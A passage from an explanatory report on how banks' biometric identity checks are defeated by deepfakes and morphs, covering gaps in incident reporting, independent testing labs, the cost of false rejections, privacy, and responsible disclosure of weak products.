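Insurers, regulators and buyers could more easily judge these checks if they knew how often criminals defeat them. According to Biometric Update, Europol recommends a common coding scheme and international collection of data on real-world attacks, because police forces have no shared way of reporting or coding attacks on biometrics.

Existing reporting duties do not fill the gap. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, a category that excludes most identity checks at banks. EU financial rules require banks to report major technology incidents, but one account opened with a fake selfie would be much too small to qualify. The US Treasury's financial crime unit came closer to a common code in November 2024, when it asked banks to include a particular phrase in reports of suspected deepfake fraud so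 that analysts could find them. But those reports are confidential, and a bank can file one only if it notices the deepfake.

The World Economic Forum recommends that banks use standard internal labels for cases, such as "suspected face swap", and send confirmed results back to vendors. The labels would be most useful if they also recorded which step failed. A count of "deepfake fraud" would combine the altered selfies in Amsterdam with the altered cards in Hong Kong, and a regulator would need to tell them apart to prevent both.

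Independent tests can measure some of what incident reports miss. eu-LISA and its partners, which include Europol and the border agency Frontex, call the evaluation of biometric technology in the EU "fragmented and inconsistent". They argue for an independent European capability to test it, which they say would help authorities choose products and help organisations comply with the AI Act. These agencies use or manage biometric systems, so they would benefit from better information about what they buy.

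The United States already has something similar in NIST's public evaluations and the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which provided many of the best figures on morphs and liveness checks. Certificates would hardly have shown buyers how widely products vary, because vendors commission them one at a time and can leave bad results unpublished. A public laboratory would have to keep changing its attacks, though, or vendors would learn to pass its test without becoming much better at stopping criminals.

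### What stricter checks cost

Every additional test gives honest customers another way to fail. Rantahalvari and colleagues measured the trade-off between false rejections and missed attacks for motion sensors, which can reveal that nobody is holding the phone. One method rejected none of the genuine selfies but missed 43.8% of simulated attacks. Another rejected 2.37% of genuine selfies and missed 32.0% of the attacks.

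If 100 attackers and 100,000 honest people applied to a bank, the second method would stop about 12 more attackers and reject about 2,370 more honest people, or about 200 for each extra attacker. The experiment used 30 seated volunteers, one model of phone and only 35 simulated attacks, so a bank's figures could be quite different. The researchers also intended motion as extra evidence rather than as a test on its own. An attacker who injects video on a phone he is holding may produce normal motion.

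A bank can still reject a customer after the account is open. In *Fighting AI Compliance*, Yulia Petrova describes business owners who complain that online banks froze their money or closed their accounts without explanation, and she attributes this partly to automated compliance software. These complaints do not establish how many of the closures were mistakes, but they show why a right of appeal matters, particularly for a small company that cannot pay its staff while it waits.

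Some people cannot use a face check or have no suitable phone, so the US federal guidelines include a way to verify identity without biometrics. These alternatives have to be nearly as secure as the face check, and verifying someone at a branch appointment costs much more than checking a selfie.

Stronger checks can also collect more personal data than customers realise. The motion recordings that Rantahalvari and colleagues used to detect fakes could also distinguish the volunteers from one another, with an equal error rate of about 1%, although only within a single session on the same phone. A bank that kept such recordings to catch fraud would therefore hold another biometric. The World Economic Forum recommends keeping as little biometric data as possible for as short a time as possible, but this makes it harder for a bank to search earlier applications for the same face.

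Publishing weaknesses creates a similar conflict. The World Economic Forum withheld the names of tool makers and the details of attack techniques to reduce misuse, and the US government published its liveness results under aliases. Naming a weak product immediately can help criminals target the banks that use it, but if the laboratory never names it, other banks may keep buying it. A laboratory can tell the vendor first, allow a fixed time for repairs and then publish error rates for each broad class of attack, without explaining how to carry out the attacks. This works only if the deadline is firm, because a vendor whose product fails has an incentive to ask for more time.
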